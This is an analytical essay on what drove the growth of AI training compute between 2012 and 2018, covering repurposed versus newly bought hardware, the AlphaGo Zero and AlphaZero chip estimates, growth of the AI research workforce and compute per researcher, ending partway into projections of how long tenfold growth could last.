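Researchers outside such companies could rent GPUs from Amazon starting on 15 November 2010, almost two years before AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge. NVIDIA's *GPU Supercomputing Now Available On Demand From Amazon Web Services* (2010) describes this as the first time businesses could get such chips on demand. Each machine had two Tesla M2050 GPUs. Amazon (2010) named oil and gas exploration, graphics rendering and engineering design among the fields already using GPUs. Three years later, Amazon's *New GPU instance enables high-performance 3D graphics processing from the AWS cloud* (2013) introduced another type of GPU machine for jobs such as creating video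 and streaming games.

These machines fit Hernandez's picture well, because Amazon had bought them with other customers in mind and anyone who wanted to train a neural network could start using them within minutes. The price was $2.10 an hour, according to *Amazon Launches Supercomputing In The Cloud* (Babcock, 2010). At that rate, renting two GPUs for the five and a half days that AlexNet took would have cost about $280. The actual cost would have been somewhat higher, because the rented cards were slower than the gaming cards, but still affordable for a student without a gaming PC.

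Google's cloud began offering GPUs much later. On 21 February 2017, Google announced a public trial with up to eight GPUs per machine (Barrus, 2017, *GPUs are now available for Google Compute Engine and Cloud Machine Learning*). By September the service had left its trial phase, and Google was preparing to add a faster GPU (AIwire, 2017). IBM and Microsoft had announced plans that spring to put newer GPUs in their clouds.

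By this time the providers were openly seeking AI customers. Barrus recommends the GPUs for deep learning before he lists other uses, such as converting video and analysing seismic data. The GPUs that providers bought for these customers therefore count as new AI hardware. Of the two clouds Hernandez named, only Amazon's rented out GPUs at the start of the boom. Google began renting GPUs to the public more than four years after AlexNet.

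### Why companies paid for larger runs

Results kept improving as training runs grew. Dean reports that the winning error rate in the ImageNet challenge fell from 11.7% in 2013 to 2.3% in 2017, while a person with about 20 hours of practice has an error rate just above 5%. Only part of this improvement came from compute. Hernandez later found that newer algorithms could match AlexNet's accuracy with 25 times less compute. But companies could see that the best systems were also large without knowing how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from algorithms.

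Spending on hardware also started very low. AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards that together cost around $1,000. OpenAI said in 2018 that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, up to several thousand times as much. That hardware could be reused, so each run's share of the cost was much lower. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that private investment in AI start-ups rose from about $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. A few million dollars is around 0.01% of the 2018 figure.

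For companies with many users, training looked cheap compared with inference. Hernandez argues that if running a model could force Google to double its data centres, Google would readily spend a lot on training it well. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year running a model and $1 million training it. Doubling the training budget raises the total by only 9%. If the extra training produces a model that is just as good but 10% cheaper to run, it pays for itself within a year.

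Inference costs work as an explanation for speech recognition or translation, but AlphaGo Zero and the program that played Dota had no paying users. The companies behind them must have had other reasons to train them, such as publicity or a belief that the same methods would later make money. So inference costs explain why large companies bought so many chips better than they explain the largest training runs of the period.

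Saving researchers' time was another reason to train on more chips. Goyal and colleagues write that long training times hold back research. Ten ResNet-50 experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, take twelve days on 8 GPUs and ten hours on 256. The company pays for about 10% more GPU time and gets its answer eleven days earlier. Trained researchers were in short supply, so the extra spending was easy to justify.

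## How much of the 2012 to 2018 rise existing hardware can account for

Training compute grew about 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Some of this growth came from longer runs and better utilization, which required no extra machines, and some came from faster chips, which had to be newly made. Only the increase in the number of chips could have come from machines already in use for other work. Existing hardware can therefore account for at most that increase, and its actual share depends on where the added chips came from.

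### One increase, factor by factor

The comparison is easiest for Neural Architecture Search, because OpenAI had figures for its chips, their speed and its duration. Google ran this search for better network designs on 800 K40s, a GPU that Nvidia made for servers, for 28 days:

800 × 0.0042 petaflop/s × 28 days × 0.33 ≈ 31 petaflop/s-days

That is about 5,400 times AlexNet's total. OpenAI assumed the same utilization for both runs, so it cancels out and three factors remain:

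| | AlexNet | Architecture search | Ratio | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 800 | 400 | 70% |
| Peak speed per chip (teraflop/s) | 1.58 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 11% |
| Duration (days) | 5.5 | 28 | 5.1 | 19% |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. The share for the number of chips is log 400 / log 5,400 = 0.70. A tenfold increase therefore counts the same whether it comes from more chips or longer runs.

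The assumed utilization makes little difference. OpenAI's other method, counting operations, gives 22 petaflop/s-days, which would mean the GPUs ran at about 23% of their peak speed. On that figure, the total grew about 4,100-fold, and the number of chips accounts for 72% of the growth.

What counts as one run matters more. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) report training 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. On average, each network trained on one GPU for 42 hours and used about 0.0024 petaflop/s-days, less than half as much as AlexNet. OpenAI had good reason to count the search as a single run, since the scores from all the networks were used to find one design. But no single network needed more hardware than a student could have had at home.

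### The same split for other runs

OpenAI's calculations also cover several other systems, including the image recognition models VGG and Xception and the translation model Seq2Seq. The comparison should also include AlphaGo Zero, the end point of the 300,000-fold rise, but the number of chips it used is uncertain.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives AlphaGo Zero's compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) reports two runs, one of 3 days and a larger one of 40 days, but not how many machines played the games from which the program learned.

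*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post, works this number out from the shorter run. The program played 4.9 million games in 72 hours and took 0.4 seconds per move. At an average of 211 moves per game, that is about 414 million seconds of thinking. To fit that into 72 hours, or 259,200 seconds, about 1,600 machines must have played at once. If each had four TPUs, the run used about 6,380 TPUs. The longer run had 29 million games. Its network was twice as deep, so the post assumes 0.8 seconds per move. The same calculation gives about 1,400 machines, or 5,700 TPUs.

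The weakest part of the estimate is that it assumes four TPUs per machine. Silver and colleagues describe such a machine for AlphaGo Zero's matches against other programs, but don't say whether self-play used the same kind. One machine may also have played several games at once. But DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs for self-play in AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, so the estimate is probably the right order of magnitude.

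| Run | More chips | Faster chips | Longer run | Total growth since AlexNet | Share from more chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 2× | 3.2× | 2.7× | 18× | 24% |
| Seq2Seq | 4× | 2.2× | 1.8× | 16× | 50% |
| Xception | 30× | 5.4× | 5.5× | 880× | 50% |
| Architecture search | 400× | 2.7× | 5.1× | 5,400× | 70% |
| AlphaGo Zero | about 2,800× | about 16× | 7.3× | 320,000× | about 63% |

For AlphaGo Zero, the figure for faster chips also includes any change in utilization, because it is what remains after dividing the growth by the other two factors. Even if the run used only a quarter as many TPUs, the number of chips would still account for 52% of the growth.

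In the three largest runs, then, the number of chips accounts for 50% to 70% of the growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds more balanced growth in later systems, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both rising 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025.

### What published analyses attribute the growth to

Thompson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by elimination. They estimate that compute grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019. The move to GPUs had brought a total gain of about 35-fold, and Moore's law was fading, so neither could explain this growth. They conclude that much of the increase came from running models for longer on more machines, and they consider this an unattractive source of growth because costs rise almost as fast as compute.

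Their examples from image recognition show how unevenly this happened. AlexNet used 2 GPUs for five to six days, and ResNeXt-101 in 2017 used 8 GPUs for a little over ten, only a sevenfold increase in chip-days over five years. NoisyStudent, in 2019, used about 1,000 TPUs for six days. That is more than 500 times AlexNet's chip-days, almost entirely because it used more chips. A leading network could still train on a single server in 2017, and only a handful of projects used the machines behind the 300,000-fold rise.

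Sevilla and colleagues see the same divide in their data. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a group of models appeared that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the trend predicted. The compute used to train other models continued to double about every 5.7 months. At that rate, compute would have grown about 1,500-fold in the five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

The world's stock of hardware grows gradually, so for training compute to jump as much as it did within a few months in 2015, some companies must have been giving single projects a much larger share of the hardware they had or could buy. Sevilla and colleagues presume that larger training budgets made this possible, but they offer no financial accounts to confirm it, and they aren't confident that the large models form a separate group.

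*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) comes closest to separating the contribution of existing hardware from that of new purchases. It divides the 300,000-fold rise between Moore's law and "increased spending/parallelization", much as Hernandez did in his 2023 interview. It combines spending and parallelization because a researcher with a fixed amount of time needs both the money for many GPUs and a method that can use them. Their combined share would be the same whether a company bought new GPUs or took them from another department.

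Cost estimates have the same limitation. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) finds that the cost of a final training run grew by about half an order of magnitude a year from 2009 to 2022, or roughly 300-fold over five years. But Epoch AI calculated these costs from each model's training compute and the price-performance of GPUs, so a run on idle servers has the same estimated cost as one on newly bought servers. Rising estimates therefore don't show that developers bought more hardware.

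The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) attributes the growth mainly to companies' increasing willingness to allocate data-centre resources to large training runs. "Allocate" can refer to machines a company already had or to machines it has just bought for these runs.

### The stock of hardware and a run's share of it

To see how much existing hardware could explain at most, it helps to rewrite the formula for training compute:

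C = S × f × T × U

S is the combined peak speed of all installed hardware, and f is the fraction of it that the run occupies. S × f replaces the number of chips times the speed of each. T and U are still the duration and the utilization.

S grows only when someone makes and installs new hardware, while f grows when AI training takes a larger share of existing hardware. For example, a graphics card that a gamer bought in 2015 and a laboratory took over in 2017 adds to S in 2015 and to f in 2017.

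Calculating S exactly would require the sales of every GPU model in every year, minus discarded cards, and a decision about how to count CPUs, which make up much of the stock but are poor at training. But the split depends only on how much S grew, so a range of assumptions about that growth is enough to bound f.

Suppose that the world spent about the same on hardware each year and that chips followed Moore's law. S then grew about sevenfold over the period. AlphaGo Zero's run lasted 7.3 times as long as AlexNet's, so with constant utilization f must have grown by:

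320,000 / (7 × 7.3) ≈ 6,300

Moore's law is probably too slow for the hardware that matters, since GPUs spread through data centres in these years and Google began installing TPUs. The faster S grew, the less is left for f:

| Growth of the stock, S | Growth of the run's share, f | Part of the total growth due to f |
|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | 6,300-fold | 69% |
| 32-fold (doubling every year) | 1,400-fold | 57% |
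| 100-fold | 440-fold | 48% |

Utilization could push the figure up. If AlphaGo Zero used 5,700 TPUs, each sustained about 8 trillion operations per second. Jouppi and colleagues give the TPU's peak speed as 92 trillion, so utilization may have been only 9%, compared with the 33% that OpenAI assumed for AlexNet. In that case f grew about 23,000-fold with a sevenfold rise in S, and accounts for 79% of the growth. (The 92 trillion applies to 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers the TPU runs at a quarter of that speed, and utilization would be about 35%, close to AlexNet's.)

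Prices offer a rough check. If the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost $5 million, the middle of OpenAI's range, it was 5,000 times as expensive as AlexNet's $1,000 pair of cards. OpenAI also put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. If the budget was similar in 2012, the hardware for the largest run rose from one billionth of a year's purchases to one part in 200,000. By this measure, f rose 5,000-fold, not far from the 6,300 above.

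AlphaGo Zero's hardware may have cost more. Carey quotes a report that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, put the cost at up to $35 million, which would make the increase up to 35,000-fold. Both figures are rough, because OpenAI's reflected its belief about other companies' equipment as well as its own, and Hassabis's covers hardware that other DeepMind projects also used.

So the growth of f probably accounts for between half and four fifths of the rise. This is an upper bound on repurposing, possibly well above the true share, because f also grows when newly bought chips go straight to AI. Suppose the world has a million equally fast servers and none of them trains neural networks. If a laboratory buys 1,000 more and uses them all for one run, f rises from zero to about 0.1%, although no existing server was repurposed.

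### Where the record runs got their chips

The only way to get below the upper bound is to look at the machines themselves. For the best-known large runs, this much is known:

| Run | Hardware | Owner | Original purpose | Evidence of an earlier job outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2 GTX 580 cards | the Toronto team | designed for games | none |
| Architecture search, 2016 | 800 K40 GPUs | Google | probably bought for training neural networks | none |
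| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | about 5,700 TPUs (estimated), 64 GPUs, 19 CPU servers | Google | TPUs designed for inference | none for these particular chips |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 5,000 first-generation and 64 second-generation TPUs | Google | first generation designed for inference, second for both training and inference | none for these particular chips |

The evidence that the K40s were AI hardware is Google's decision in 2013 to buy ordinary GPUs for training while it developed the TPU. The K40 was older than the K80, which Jouppi and colleagues say neural-network researchers often chose in 2015, so Google had probably already used the 800 cards in other AI experiments by late 2016, when Zoph and Le published. That reuse made the search cheaper, but moving a GPU from one AI project to another isn't repurposing in the strict sense.

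Google was also adding faster GPUs at the time. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) describes a second search, eight months after the first, that took four days on 500 of the newer P100s. Google was probably buying GPUs for research, since the group could replace hundreds of them with a new model so soon.

### AlphaZero and the inference chips

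AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Among these runs, it is the best candidate for one that used repurposed hardware, because most of its chips were of a type designed for another job. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network.

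The first-generation TPUs provided nearly all of the computing power. The 5,000 chips had a combined peak of 460,000 trillion operations per second, while the 64 newer TPUs had at most 11,500 trillion, even if each was a device with four chips. The older chips therefore supplied about 98% of the total. If they worked with 16-bit numbers, which would have cut them to a quarter of their top speed, they still supplied about 91%.

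The first TPUs were of little use for calculating gradients, but Google had built them for inference, and self-play is almost entirely inference. To choose a move, the program runs its network forward many times on possible future positions, without changing any parameters. Because the algorithm spends most of a training run on self-play, the chips were suited to most of the work.

In its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero used nearly 400 times as much computation for self-play as for training. It played about a billion moves and simulated 1,600 continuations for each, which comes to about 1.7 trillion forward passes. It trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions. Training on a position takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, so the training equals about 4.3 billion forward passes. Training ran on 64 GPUs, and self-play ran on TPUs.

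DeepMind's use of 5,000 of Google's inference chips is the clearest support for OpenAI's suggestion that companies could repurpose such chips for larger training runs. But the fact that Google designed the chips for inference doesn't show that these 5,000 had been used for it. Google may have taken them from its services for users, or it may have installed extra ones for DeepMind.

According to Jouppi and colleagues, six applications made up 95% of the work on Google's TPUs in July 2016. Four were neural networks of the kinds used in search and translation, and these made up 90% of the work. The other two, an image-recognition network and DeepMind's AlphaGo, together made up 5%. So Google already had a large fleet serving users and had given DeepMind part of it. If DeepMind's share was still below 5% when it used 5,000 TPUs for AlphaZero, Google must have had more than 100,000 TPUs. Otherwise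 DeepMind's share had grown, either because Google reassigned existing chips to it or because Google installed new ones.

AlphaZero's training runs were short enough that a company could lend out chips for them when its users were less active. AlphaZero needed 4 hours for the first 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps in chess, so the whole chess run probably took about 9 hours. Assuming a similarly steady pace, shogi took about 13 hours and Go about 34. AlphaGo Zero's longer run lasted 40 days, which would have included every daily peak in traffic.

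Hassabis's remark that other DeepMind projects shared the hardware suggests that it came from a pool DeepMind had for its own research. If so, most of AlphaGo Zero's chips were AI hardware from the day Google installed them. But Carey got the remark from a press report, and the pool may have included machines taken from elsewhere.

### Enough hardware existed in 2012

Whether the world already had enough hardware for these runs is much clearer than whether anyone used it.

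Neural Architecture Search would have needed about 2,100 GTX 580s, the gaming card used to train AlexNet, for the same 28 days. At around $500 each, the cards would have cost about $1 million. AlphaGo Zero averaged 46.5 petaflop/s for 40 days. A GTX 580 at 33% utilization sustains about 0.52 teraflop/s, so 89,000 cards could have matched it for about $45 million. That is less than 0.005% of the $1 trillion the world spent on hardware each year. If gamers owned 10 million cards of this speed, the run would have needed fewer than 1% of them.

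Both projects also suited scattered machines. The cards' small memory might have caused trouble for the deeper networks, and 89,000 cards in people's homes would have been very hard to coordinate, but neither project would have required a new factory.

Researchers in 2012 lacked a reason to attempt a project of this size. They hadn't yet invented the self-play method or the very deep type of network that AlphaGo Zero used, and few had seen evidence that such a project would be worthwhile. This supports the weaker reading of Hernandez's explanation, which is that the world had so much computing hardware relative to AI's needs that supply didn't limit the field.

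The evidence doesn't show that laboratories took over the machines of 2012. Of the four runs in the table, only AlexNet used chips that existed then. The K40 came out after AlexNet, and Google first installed TPUs in 2015. If the other three runs repurposed machines, someone had bought those machines for another job only a few years earlier, while the stock of hardware was growing.

The existing hardware that matters to a company is also mostly its own. Google could use its own data centres, rent from other companies or buy more hardware, but it couldn't use the graphics cards in gamers' computers. A training run that used a tiny fraction of the world's hardware could therefore use a substantial fraction of Google's TPUs, and Google would then have had to add more to keep its services running.

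### A range for the repurposed share

Neither OpenAI nor Thompson and colleagues, Sevilla and colleagues or Epoch AI estimate how much of the growth came from repurposed machines. The available figures allow a range, which depends mostly on what one assumes about the TPUs:

| Assumption | Part of the growth from existing hardware |
|---|---|
| Only machines with a documented earlier job outside AI count | 0% |
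| AlphaGo Zero's TPUs came from other services, and the earlier runs used AI hardware | up to about a third |
| Every increase in a run's share of the world's stock was repurposing | about 50% to 80% |

The middle case compares AlphaGo Zero with the architecture search, which used a sixtieth of the compute. If Google could have offered DeepMind only a set of GPUs like the 800 K40s, access to the TPUs made the last 60-fold increase possible. On the logarithmic scale, 60-fold is 32% of the growth since AlexNet. That share is an upper limit for this case, because part of the 60-fold increase came from a longer run and much of the rest from the TPU's higher speed. The increase in the number of chips alone, from 800 to about 5,700, accounts for 15% of the growth.

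Across the field as a whole, existing hardware certainly contributed more than the lower bound of zero. Students trained networks on gaming PCs, Amazon rented out GPUs it had bought for other customers, and Google's experiments of 2011 and 2012 probably ran on spare servers. But the 300,000-fold figure measures only the largest runs, and such machines contributed little to those from about 2014.

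The true share is probably below a third. Google had been buying GPUs for training since 2013, and Hassabis's account suggests DeepMind had its own hardware. The upper bound would require nearly every chip in the largest runs to have come from a job outside AI, and there is no direct evidence of that for any of those runs.

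## How fast the number of AI researchers grew

Hernandez also claimed that compute grew faster than the research workforce, which could still be true wherever the chips came from. To match the growth in training compute, the number of researchers would have had to grow about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2018 and four- or fivefold a year since then. The measures below grew by 4% to 47% a year, and each misses a different group of people.

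### New doctorates

US universities awarded about 2,500 doctorates in computing in 2013 and more than 3,900 in 2023, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). The number grew by about 4% a year.

A rising share of these graduates specialised in AI. *Education*, a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), puts AI's share of new US computer science doctorates at 10.2% in 2010, 14.9% in 2020 and 19.1% in 2021. If the total number of computing doctorates rose by about half between 2010 and 2021, the number in AI nearly tripled, which is about 10% a year. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, which is also about 10% a year.

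The AI Index takes its doctorate figures from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association sends to North American computing departments. Only 141 of 226 departments responded in 2025, according to the *Taulbee Survey 2025*, so the totals miss some graduates, and year-to-year changes may only reflect which departments replied. Figures also differ between editions of the index. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) reports that one in five 2020 graduates specialized in AI and machine learning, well above the later figure of 14.9%.

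Inside Higher Ed reports that AI accounted for 28% of doctorates in computer science, computer engineering and information in one year of the survey. If the same share applied to the 3,900 doctorates of 2023, about 1,100 would have been in AI, compared with perhaps 230 in 2010. Even this generous estimate gives growth of only about 13% a year.

The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* follows 63 departments that replied every year, so changes in who responded don't affect the trend. These departments awarded 897 computer science doctorates, across all specialties, in 2020 and 1,351 in 2025, an average increase of 8.5% a year.

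Other countries look fairly similar. The *AI Index Report 2026* also gives figures for new doctorates in information and communication technology in 15 countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and South Korea. Together, these countries awarded about 8% more in 2023 than in 2022. The data leave out China and India, which is a serious gap because China publishes more AI research than any other country.

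The AI research workforce can grow faster than the number of new doctorates awarded each year. If a field has 1,000 researchers and 250 people join in a year, it grows by 25%, even if no more people joined than the year before. AI research may well have grown faster than 10% a year early in the boom, when the field was small. But if the number of new entrants rises by 10% every year and few people leave, the workforce's growth eventually settles at about 10% a year too.

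### Papers and their authors

The number of papers grew fastest. Dean counts more than 32 times as many machine-learning papers in 2018 as in 2009 on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. That is growth of 47% a year, and by the end of the period researchers were posting more than 100 papers a day. The number of researchers probably grew more slowly, because each may have written more papers, or begun to post papers that would once have appeared only in journals or at conferences.

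Stanford HAI's broader count of AI publications grew much more slowly, from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, or 9% a year. It includes older parts of AI, such as logic and knowledge-based systems, so it probably understates growth in the number of people who train neural networks.

Counting distinct authors at the main conferences would avoid counting a productive researcher many times. It would still miss people at companies that keep their work private, and it would miss more of them as companies publish less. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only 6 of the top 100 of 2024. Attendance figures are easier to find, but they are harder to interpret because attendees need not be researchers. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference in the index, had 26,380 attendees in 2025.

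The AI Index also estimates how many people write AI papers or file AI patents. Its figures for 2025, quoted in ETV Bharat's *India Holds World's 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026), are 220,520 people in the United States and 50,460 in India. These figures cover only one year, so they don't show growth. At 1,100 AI doctorates a year, it would take about 200 years to train as many people as the United States has, so most of them must have entered AI another way, such as from another specialty, from abroad or from an engineering job, or still be students.

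### Why universities can't train researchers much faster

According to the National Academies, the median time from starting graduate school to earning a doctorate in computer and information science was seven years in 2023. It was 7.8 years in 2018. A student who began in autumn 2013, after AlexNet's victory, would typically have finished in 2020 or 2021, after the 300,000-fold rise in training compute had ended. But students publish research before they graduate, so they start contributing before they appear in the statistics.

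Doctoral programmes have plenty of applicants. In the departments that the Computing Research Association tracks, doctoral applications from abroad rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025, and domestic ones by 44%. Many people apply to several universities, so the number of applicants may have risen less. The National Academies conclude that departments would admit more students if they had the money and faculty to train them, though they note that some less prestigious programmes may have room for more students.

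The supply of supervisors limits growth in a way that one can calculate. The median department awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor. Suppose that every graduate became a professor, that nobody ever retired, and that each new professor's students began to graduate after seven years. The number of professors N would then follow

dN/dt = 0.45 × N(t − 7)

and would grow by about 17% a year. In fact only about a third of graduates take academic jobs of any kind, which lowers the figure to about 8%, before retirements. Departments themselves expect the number of tenure-track professors to rise from 4,220 in 2024–25 to 4,721 two years later, or about 6% a year, according to Stanford HAI.

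Universities have occasionally done better than that. US computing doctorates rose from around 1,000 in 2003 to almost 2,200 in 2008, also 17% a year. The National Academies attribute this to new research funding, more students from abroad, and the collapse of the dot-com boom, which left fewer jobs in industry and drove people into graduate school. A boom in AI hiring instead draws people away from graduate school.

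American doctoral programmes also depend on visas. Students on temporary visas received 51% of US computing doctorates in 2012 and 58% in 2022. Nearly all new PhDs start their careers in the United States, but those from abroad need work visas, which are subject to quotas. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. People who stay away may do the same research elsewhere, so the decline matters more for American companies than for the number of researchers worldwide.

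The next few years look worse for the supply of new researchers in the United States. New enrolment in computer science doctorates fell by 15% in 2025 in the departments the Computing Research Association tracks. The number of doctorates awarded reached a record that year because the graduates had started around 2021, when intakes were much larger. Most students in the smaller 2025 intake will graduate after 2030.

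Companies compete with universities for the people who could train the next generation of researchers. The share of new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022, according to Stanford HAI, but a later edition of its report shows that it had fallen to 62.75% by 2024. Pay is an obvious reason to choose industry, since the median salary for computing research positions in 2023 was $170,000 in industry and $110,000 in universities, for nine months' work. When a professor leaves for a company, the company gains a researcher immediately, but the university produces roughly one fewer PhD graduate every two years until it finds a replacement.

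It's less clear that a shortage of doctorates held research back. The National Academies find that the supply of doctorates has largely kept pace with demand for research posts at leading universities and in industry. The unfilled posts are mainly at teaching universities and in national security. They have no direct measure of demand, and their finding covers all of computing. In AI, they expect supply to lag whenever demand rises quickly.

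### People who changed fields

Many people did move into AI from other work, and some of them moved very quickly.

The rise in AI doctorates is partly an example of this. Between 2010 and 2021, the total number of computing doctorates grew by a factor of about 1.5, and AI's share of computer science doctorates grew by a factor of nearly 1.9. On a logarithmic scale, students choosing AI over another specialty accounted for about 60% of the growth in AI doctorates, and universities training more people accounted for the other 40%. Growth in AI compute can be split in the same way, into growth in the total stock of chips and growth in the share used for AI.

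Established researchers could switch sooner, because they didn't need another degree. Most of the people who entered the ImageNet challenge with neural networks the year after AlexNet won were presumably computer vision researchers who had dropped their old methods, since a year was too short to train many new researchers.

Dean describes the team behind DistBelief at Google as a mix of researchers and systems engineers. He had worked on parallel training of neural networks in 1990, before most of the field lost interest, so some of the experience the boom required already existed. Engineers without that background could still address one of the main obstacles to larger runs by building the software that spreads a network over many machines.

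Hernandez is another example. He had been a data scientist at the video-streaming company Twitch, and the analysis of training compute was his first project at OpenAI. He told Koehler and colleagues that his team there was mostly former physicists, and that people with doctorates make up only part of the field.

These cases show that people can move into AI research in a year or two, though they don't show how many did. The 220,520 American authors and inventors far outnumber the doctorates awarded each year, which suggests that many did. So the length of a doctorate can't fully explain why the workforce grew more slowly than compute.

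A better reason may be that there were fewer people to move into AI. AI already accounted for a tenth of new computer science doctorates in 2010, so even if every student had switched to it, the number could have grown only tenfold. By 2024 AI made up 40.9% of all computer science publications, according to Stanford HAI, so its share could grow only by another factor of about 2.4. Physicists and mathematicians enlarge the pool, but not thousands of times. AlexNet's hardware, by contrast, cost about a billionth of what the world spent on computing equipment in a year.

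### Could one company's staff keep up with its compute?

A small company can grow much faster than the field because it can hire people who are already trained. If a company has 50 researchers and its training compute grows fivefold a year, it would need to hire 200 more in the first year for its research staff to grow as fast. That is fewer than a fifth of the people who complete an AI doctorate in the United States each year, and the company can also recruit from universities and other companies.

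After two years the company would need 1,250 researchers, which is possible if it has enough money. In the third year it would have to hire 5,000 more, which is more than the number of computing doctorates US universities awarded in 2023. After five years it would need about 156,000 researchers, or 71% of all the AI authors and inventors in the country.

So a company's research staff could plausibly keep up with its compute for about two years, or three with very aggressive hiring. At the tenfold growth of 2012 to 2018, the company would have 5,000 researchers after only two years. Hiring from competitors also doesn't add researchers to the field, so several companies can't all grow like this for long by hiring from one another.

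### Training compute per researcher

The different series give these annual growth factors:

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs (OpenAI) | 2012 to 2018 | about 10× |
| Training compute (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2010 to 2022 | about 4× |
| Leading language models (Epoch AI) | since 2020 | about 5× |
| World's AI computing capacity (Stanford HAI) | since 2022 | 3.3× |
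| Machine-learning papers on arXiv (Dean) | 2009 to 2018 | 1.47× |
| New AI doctorates, US (estimate) | 2010 to 2021 | about 1.10× |
| AI publications (Stanford HAI) | 2013 to 2024 | 1.09× |
| Computing doctorates, US (National Academies) | 2013 to 2023 | 1.04× |

Dividing the growth of training compute by the growth of the workforce gives the growth of training compute per researcher. None of the series measures the workforce directly, so the result depends on which one stands in for it:

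| Stand-in for the number of researchers | Compute per researcher, 2012 to 2018 | Compute per researcher, since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| New AI doctorates | 9.1× a year | 4.5× a year |
| AI publications | 9.2× a year | 4.6× a year |
| Machine-learning papers on arXiv | 6.8× a year | 3.4× a year |
| Assumed doubling every year | 5× a year | 2.5× a year |

The right-hand column assumes that doctorates and arXiv papers have kept growing at their earlier rates. The last row is deliberately too high, since none of the series doubled every year. Even at that rate, compute per researcher would have grown fivefold a year in the early period. Hernandez's claim about relative speed therefore holds for any reasonable measure of the number of researchers.

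Compute for the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold in the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Per researcher, the rise was about 44,000-fold if the workforce grew as fast as the number of arXiv papers, and about 190,000-fold if it grew as fast as the number of AI doctorates. But these ratios compare one training run with the whole field, and the average researcher never had access to the largest run. World computing capacity is a better guide to the compute available to the average researcher. Since 2022 it has grown about three times as fast per year as AI publications, although much of it is used for inference.

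Google's first architecture search used 4,100 to 5,400 times as much compute as AlexNet, but had two authors to AlexNet's three. Compute per author thus rose between 6,000- and 8,000-fold in about four years. Author lists leave out the engineers who kept the 800 GPUs running, so the true increase per person was smaller, but the project clearly didn't need 5,000 times as many researchers as AlexNet.

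Neural networks may also have needed fewer people from the start. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that AlexNet took far fewer people to create than most of the hand-built systems it beat.

### Universities and companies

AI researchers and computing power are now mostly in different kinds of institutions. Universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry produced 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI, whose figures exclude publications with no known affiliation. Of the 95 notable AI models that Epoch AI listed for 2025, companies produced 87 on their own, universities produced one, and companies and universities produced five together.

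This is indirect evidence about access to compute. Epoch AI chooses models by criteria such as record performance, historical importance and citations, and a university group may have good reasons to study existing models instead of training a new one. Companies also have larger engineering teams and more data. But in 2012, three people at a university could train the world's best image-recognition network on about $1,000 worth of graphics cards, and the change since then is hard to explain without compute.

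If a university group spends the same amount on hardware every year and computing per dollar doubles every two years, the group's compute grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. The compute used to train leading language models grows by a factor of five a year, so the gap between the two widens 3.5-fold a year, or about 500-fold in five years. To keep up, the group would have to multiply its hardware budget by 3.5 every year.

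Universities still publish most AI research, and they produced most of the top-cited AI publications in every year from 2021 to 2024. But a few companies account for most of the growth in compute per researcher.

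## 2018 to 2022: predictions that the growth would run out

A company can quickly increase its training compute by giving one run a larger share of the chips it already has, but only until that share gets large. It can lengthen runs and improve utilization only so far, so once the run's share of the installed stock, f, stops rising, training compute can grow only as fast as factories produce new and better chips. Spending has a similar limit, because a company can multiply a small budget by ten but not one that already takes up most of its revenue.

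If the growth after 2012 used up a reserve of chips or money, it had to slow eventually. Between 2018 and 2022, several researchers tried to predict when that would happen.

### How long tenfold growth could last

Start from hardware worth $5 million, the middle of OpenAI's range for the largest runs of 2018, and suppose that compute grows tenfold a year while the length of the runs stays the same. If chips never become cheaper, the cost of the hardware also grows tenfold a year. If price-performance improves tenfold every n years, the cost grows more slowly, and the time it takes to reach a given amount is:

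years = log10(amount / $5 million) / (1 − 1/n)

| Price-performance | Cost growth per year | Years to $1 billion | Years to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 10× | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| Tenfold every 12 years | 8.3× | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| Tenfold every 4 years | 5.6× | 3.1 | 7.1 |

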